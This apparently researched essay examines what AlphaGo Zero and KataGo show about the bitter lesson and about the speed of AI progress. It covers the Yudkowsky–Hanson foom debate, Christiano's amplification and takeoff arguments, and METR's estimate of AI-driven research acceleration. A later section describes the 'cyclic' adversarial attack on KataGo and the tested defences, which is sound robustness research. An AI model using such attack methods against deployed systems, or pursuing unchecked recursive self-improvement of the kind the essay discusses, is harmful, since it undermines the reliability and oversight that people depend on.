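KataGo provides the best measurements of what human expertise can add. Wu trained it from random play, with no human games (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, so KataGo was roughly 50 times more efficient.

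Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in training runs of about two days, and estimated how much longer the program would need to train without each one.

| Improvement | Type | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Searching fully on only some moves, so that more games finish | General | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the failures from the training data | General | 1.25 times |
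| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Supplying facts such as which stones a ladder can capture, plus two endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

The general improvements make training about 3.6 times faster and the Go-specific ones about 2.6 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 9.1 times. Wu thinks this understates the gain, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Some of the remaining difference from ELF probably comes from engineering.

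The line between Go-specific and general techniques is not sharp. Predicting who will own each point only makes sense in Go, but it helps for a general reason. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, its wrong prediction about that corner shows where the problem was, which the final result alone does not. Wu suggests that other learning systems could benefit from predicting the parts of a result as well as the whole.

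The numbers fit Sutton's argument fairly well. If computation doubles every two years, a researcher who ignored all of KataGo's Go-specific improvements could have made up the 2.6-fold loss in less than three years just by waiting. But the larger gain, 3.6-fold, came from better general methods rather than Go expertise or extra hardware. Finding those methods took the kind of human ingenuity Brooks wanted to count.

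### Is the lesson about strength or efficiency?

Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a program that learns faster with expert help does not refute it. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for his weaker claim, that expertise eventually becomes unnecessary, but Go provides little evidence for his stronger claim, that expertise eventually holds a program back.

Built-in Go knowledge evidently did not stop KataGo from improving with more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest publicly available Go system at the time. By then its developers had trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as in Wu's original run, and it still used hand-engineered inputs such as ladder information. Nobody has repeated Wu's comparisons at that scale, so the Go-specific inputs might now be helping, doing nothing or slightly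 limiting the program.

Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton says computation "ultimately" wins but doesn't say when. Deep Blue, which Sutton presents as a victory for search, also used about 8,000 features to evaluate chess positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses that it would have easily beaten anything built with AlphaZero's approach in 1997. The arithmetic supports his guess. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed about 10^12 operations a second, so AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have taken it around 10,000 years. A researcher deciding what to build needs to know when computation will overtake expertise, and the bitter lesson gives no way to work that out.

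### What does "zero" leave out beyond games?

After AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs moved to human text. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues had found by 2024 to be trained with more than 10^23 operations, 69 were language models. None of the 81 that came out after Zero was a game-playing system. The leading models of 2026 still start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict huge quantities of mostly human-written text, and go through reinforcement learning afterwards.

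Several well-known systems have removed some of the human examples from that later stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning (hence "Zero"). Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The problems and the pretraining text still came largely from people, and the model could already solve some competition problems before this training. R1-Zero also tended to mix languages and write reasoning that was hard to read, so DeepSeek added some worked examples when it trained the main R1 model.

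*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also removes the human-written problems. A language model invents small programming puzzles, a computer checks them by running the code, and the same model tries to solve them. The model gets the most reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time. "Zero" means that this stage of training uses no outside problems or answers, but the model had already been pretrained. The gains grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 percentage points for one with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

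AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is the closest relative of AlphaZero. It combines a network with tree search and learns from proofs checked by the programming language Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) reports that its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from steps in human-written proofs. The team also turned about a million human problems into 80 million formal statements for it to practise on. AlphaProof did not need a human proof for each statement, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started by learning from human data.

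All three systems use computation to go beyond the human examples they started with, which supports Sutton's weaker claim, but none of them tests whether the human start was necessary. We have good reason to expect it to matter more here than in Go. A Go game between two random players always produces a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A random network would almost never write a valid proof, so it would have almost no reward to learn from without pretraining to produce the first successes.

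### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and cannot take AI beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as someone's health, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which by their account started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. This supports learning from experience, but it also shows how useful it can be to start with human data.

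Sutton was more critical of language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that they learn what a person would say, have no real goal, and get no feedback from the world about whether they were right. He accepted that they use massive computation but said they also depend on human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson.

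Patel replied in an essay the following month. He agreed that a system which learns everything from scratch will probably win in the end, but pointed out that AlphaGo became superhuman even though it first learned from human games. Human data can therefore be a good way to build the first very capable systems, even if later ones do better without it. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the related argument that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains, and that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution. Results so far favour Patel and Karpathy on what works now. Sutton's long-run prediction remains largely untested, because nobody has yet trained a general system from scratch on a comparable scale.

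Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the founders' "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero is a poor model for what comes next, because its simulator captured everything about its world.

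Silver, who left Google DeepMind, is making a more direct bet with Ineffable Intelligence, the London company he now leads. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in what Fortune (2026) called Europe's largest seed round. Two of its investors have described the plan. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, says Ineffable aims to go beyond the limits of human-generated data. Huang and Lin, announcing Sequoia's investment in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, described a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, with "No pre-training".

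Ineffable does not appear to have published any results yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a 33% chance that its first result would involve games or simulated environments, 18% that it would be in mathematics, and 23% that nothing would appear by the end of 2028. Another success in games would add little to what AlphaGo Zero showed. It would be much better evidence if a network that had never seen human text became strong at mathematics, because it would have to find its first proofs without help.

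## What does it say about how fast AI could improve?

In three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to a 100–0 win over the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw this as evidence in his argument with the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. They disagreed about how likely foom was, meaning a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities that leaves the rest of the world behind.

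Yudkowsky thought foom was likely, mainly because an AI that could improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as many people inventing many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology making others possible. Hanson accepted that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

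### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made his case in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017. His argument has four premises, each directed against a view he understood Hanson to hold.

1. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than the programs that had used it. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to be a barrier to rapid gains.
2. A simple architecture was enough. Hanson had expected AI to need many special-purpose components.
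3. One laboratory pulled far ahead. In Hanson's picture, specialised companies sell those components to everyone, which keeps any single team from getting a long lead.
4. The gain was fast even without self-improvement. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them.

Yudkowsky called this only "an element of evidence" and agreed that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

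His summary omits AlphaGo Zero's tree search. He describes the earlier AlphaGo as two networks feeding a tree search, and AlphaGo Zero as a single network that selects moves. But AlphaGo Zero still searched before every move, and the search added more than 2,000 Elo points to its rating. This does little to weaken the premise about simplicity, because the search is a short, general procedure. It weakens the premise about one laboratory more, because other researchers had developed and published tree search for Go, and residual networks came from published work on image recognition. DeepMind built its program from shared components, much as Hanson would have expected.

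DeepMind's lead was also short. Thomas Anthony already had a nearly identical algorithm, and in 2019 KataGo, using modest hardware, surpassed a recreation of AlphaZero. Go is therefore not an example of one laboratory staying ahead for long, though a two-year lead could still be decisive if the technology were powerful enough.

AlphaGo Zero did discard human knowledge of Go strategy, but its team relied heavily on accumulated knowledge about how to build Go programs and train neural networks. Foom would require an AI to replace the knowledge of AI researchers, which AlphaGo Zero did not do.

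### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes predictions that nobody could make by hand. AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, one more such tool. People still solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He thought broad ability would also require such combinations, so finding one more tool, or even the last one needed, would not let its discoverers overtake the world.

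Several commenters thought Hanson was treating the result as no evidence at all. One pointed out that earlier game programs had used a complex combination of parts to capture a game's structure, and that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing those parts. Another said that a long record of AI systems gaining ability without complexity would move them towards Yudkowsky's view, but that AlphaGo Zero was only one data point. Hanson agreed that such a record would be the right kind of evidence to look for. A third commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth data point, because similar networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games.

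To illustrate "weak evidence" with invented numbers, suppose someone gives Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the chance of a result like AlphaGo Zero's in a given year is 60% if Yudkowsky is right and 40% if Hanson is. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If the result were 20 times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, the 20% would rise to about 83%.

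Hanson also argued that uneventful periods count as evidence, though people tend to forget them. In the same example, a year without such a result has a probability of 40% on Yudkowsky's view and 60% on Hanson's. Such a year multiplies the odds of Yudkowsky's view by two-thirds, which lowers its probability from 27% back to 20%.

Language models have since provided much more of the evidence the commenters wanted. One general type of network, made larger and trained on more data, now does work that used to require many separate programs. This supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity much more strongly than Go did. But several companies have built such models and none has pulled far ahead, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

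### Search as amplification

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the training loop. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the loop as alternating between amplification and distillation. Amplification uses a weak decision-maker many times to reach a better decision than it could make in one attempt, as AlphaGo Zero's search does with its network. Distillation then trains the decision-maker to reach that better decision directly, as AlphaGo Zero does when it trains the network on the search's results.

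In principle the same loop could work outside games. A question-answering system could break a hard question into parts, answer each part, combine the answers, and then learn to produce the combined answer in one step.

Christiano was interested in this mainly as a way to make AI safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. A loop that improves a system's judgement might avoid this problem if each improvement keeps the system aligned with what people want. Christiano thought that letting a system "think longer" might keep it aligned, but that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not.

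How fast AI could improve this way depends on when the loop stops. It can continue only while amplification produces better decisions than the network already makes, and while something checks those decisions against reality. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that Go provides this check automatically, because every game has a winner. Breaking questions into parts provides no such check, so a system could train itself towards answers that are consistent but wrong.

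In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the loop contributes to rapid progress. A fictional AI company has models use a lot of computation on hard tasks, then trains new models to do as well with less. The scenario mentions AlphaGo as an earlier success of this method. That precedent supports the claim that the loop can work very well where results are easy to check, as they often are in programming, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly the method would improve research judgement.

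### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to AlphaGo in a 2021 debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, by which he meant that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI could become dangerous with little economic warning.

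Christiano and Yudkowsky first had to agree on how surprising AlphaGo had been. Christiano initially put DeepMind's best Go program five or six years ahead of the previous trend, measuring progress in handicap stones. Yudkowsky distrusted that measure and asked about Elo ratings. Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and that DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the program about 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from more powerful hardware, and ratings from self-play exaggerate differences between strong programs. Taking this into account, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead, and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

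He did not think the jump would carry over to general AI. Very few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind brought in a large team and far more computing power, so many improvements had not yet been found. He expected that by the time AI could transform the economy, companies would be investing so much that the easy improvements would already have been made. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo had broken the trend even though it needed little that was new compared with earlier AI. He saw no reason why the decisive advance in general AI could not also come from an area in which few people had invested.

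Christiano accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that would happen. He also objected to Yudkowsky treating AlphaGo as a success for his worldview without having predicted it. The objection is fair, given what Yudkowsky had said in 2017 about losing money. AlphaGo surprised both sides in the direction of Yudkowsky's view, which is some evidence for that view, but weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

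Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In it, he noted that AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, and concluded that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets an upper limit on AI. The claim about ability is well supported. Some people had expected a program to stall near human level once it had nobody left to learn from, and in Go that did not happen.

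### Why Go allowed such fast learning

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its 3-day run. A person playing one-hour games around the clock would need about 560 years to play that many. The program fit centuries of play into days by playing very fast on many machines, not by learning more from each game than a person does.

AlphaGo Zero could improve quickly through self-play because Go can be simulated perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and playing a game requires only computation. An AI learning which drugs work in patients would have none of these advantages, because its simulator would contain errors and each real trial could take years.

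Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that Hanson's supporters could retreat to the claim that the real world contains facts that are hard to learn quickly, however fast an AI thinks. He argued that people also took centuries to learn Go, although they had all the information they needed. He wanted anyone who relied on this claim to write it down as an assumption on which the world's survival depended, and to watch for evidence against it. This request is reasonable, but AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence against the claim, because it never had to learn anything from a slow or expensive experiment.

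The program also got better only at playing Go. Its network and search strengthened each other, but DeepMind set the rule for adjusting the weights, the search procedure and the size of the network in advance, and these did not change during a run. A stronger network did not reduce the computation needed for the next game, and the program could not redesign the way it learned. In the kind of foom Yudkowsky originally described, the system would improve those things as well.

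### Weaknesses that self-play left

A program with a high rating can also have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed this with KataGo. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly to find any way to win. It found the "cyclic" attack, in which the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

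The attack worked even when KataGo searched with up to 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already set a small fraction of self-play games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution caused the vulnerability.

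The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on, but new attackers still got through:

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack, which tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
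| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further positions | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so these games were not against a weakened program. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched longer. The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution cannot be the only cause.

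Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of choosing moves may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake they share. They consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly. Nobody outside DeepMind can run the same attack on AlphaGo Zero, but cyclic attacks have worked on a range of other Go programs.

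AlphaGo Zero's achievement stands despite these results. The attackers are poor Go players in general, and they needed a great deal of practice against their particular target. But the results weaken the inference that a steep rise in rating means an equally steep rise in dependable ability. An amateur can quickly learn to see the danger of a cyclic group, while a program far stronger than any professional kept missing versions of it after millions of training games. If a general AI trained on its own output in a similar way, its test scores could rise faster than its ability to handle opponents or situations it had never produced itself.

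### AI that speeds up AI research

By 2026 there was much more direct evidence about the speed of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. The team examined internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

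The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and adding models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

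At Anthropic, AI systems help people write code, run experiments and develop the next model. Self-play needed no people once a run had begun, but here people still make many of the decisions, and the feedback is slower and more expensive. However, this work can change the learning method itself, which AlphaGo Zero could not do, so it is much closer to the process at the centre of Yudkowsky's original argument.

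It also resembles what Christiano described in 2021. He expected AI to eventually make the whole field progress twice as fast, with the speed perhaps doubling again after six months and again after three more. If each interval were half the one before, every later doubling would happen within a year of the first. Something would eventually slow any real process down, so the important question is how far it gets before then. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, so it falls short of Christiano's milestone.

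*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Mowshowitz puts the pace several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She makes this conditional on the acceleration compounding, which one measurement of a faster pace cannot establish.

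Yudkowsky had changed his account of how fast progress might happen. In 2021 he wrote that systems had become more general with less architectural complexity than he had expected, and had improved rapidly just by using more computation. He thought this put reality even further from Hanson's position than he had argued. But it also meant that AI could reach or pass human level in interesting ways without recursive self-improvement, and might stay there for a while before any foom began. AlphaGo Zero fits this later account better than his original one because its abilities rose very quickly, but people still had to build its successor.
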